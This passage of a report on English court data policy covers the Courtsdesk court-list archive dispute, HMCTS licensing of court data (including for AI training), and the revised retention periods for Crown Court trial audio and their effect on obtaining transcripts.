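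A dispute over court lists shows why ministers are nervous. Courtsdesk, a company that made magistrates' court listings searchable for journalists, was ordered in November 2025 to delete its archive. Its founder put the archive at 4.8 million records (Leahy, *Between a Rock and a Hard Case*). Sackman told MPs that the company had broken its agreement by sharing information on at least 700 cases with an AI company, potentially including addresses and dates of birth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

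The law firm Wiggin reported that Courtsdesk denied the allegation and that the government later withdrew its demand for deletion. Sackman had also said her data officer had advised that the incident was not serious enough to refer to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. This makes the original deletion order look excessive. The archive contained no transcripts, but a trial transcript reveals far more about a person than a court list does, so the rules for sharing transcripts need to be clearer.

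HMCTS is preparing a licence for computer analysis of court lists and criminal outcomes. In the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Third Party Courts Data License* (2026), it asked journalists, researchers, legal technology firms and data companies about permitted uses, security, retention and price. This goes further than the position a minister gave in the Lords, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Court Reporting Data*, that only journalists should have the fuller data because they know the rules on contempt of court. According to the licence notice, HMCTS may add other information later. A similar licence for redacted transcripts could allow research, ban attempts to identify people and explicitly address AI training.

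### How long the recordings last

Until recently, official guidance was for Crown Courts to destroy recordings after seven years. Omar Benguit has spent 23 years in prison for a murder he says he did not commit. He had three trials, but the only surviving transcript is 40 pages of sentencing remarks, according to The Justice Gap. His lawyers believe the missing transcripts would have helped his appeal.

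In February 2026 Brian Thornton revealed that the ministry had changed the policy. He had obtained the information through freedom of information requests, as QOSHE's *Government has revised controversial policy of destroying court records, investigation reveals* (2026) explains. Staff had instructions to apply these periods from 9 October 2023:

| Result of the trial | How long the court keeps the audio |
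|---|---|
| Not guilty | 1 year |
| Sentence without prison | 7 years |
| Prison sentence | 7 years or the length of the sentence, whichever is longer |
| Life sentence | 99 years |

The ministry did not announce the change at the time. In July 2025, nearly two years after the change took effect, Open Justice UK still believed courts had no duty to keep records for more than seven years. It had therefore put off requesting older cases, until a court approved a request about a case from 2015.

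Campaigners against wrongful convictions welcomed the new periods, which are a clear improvement for prisoners serving long sentences but much worse for complainants after an acquittal. If the old guidance covered all trials, those complainants now have one year to order a transcript instead of seven. Courts sometimes keep audio longer than scheduled, but nobody can rely on that.

Julie's family, for example, wanted the transcript of a trial that ended in acquittal. Under the new policy, the audio of a trial ending in acquittal in December 2026 could be gone by the end of 2027, before HMCTS can offer any AI transcripts.
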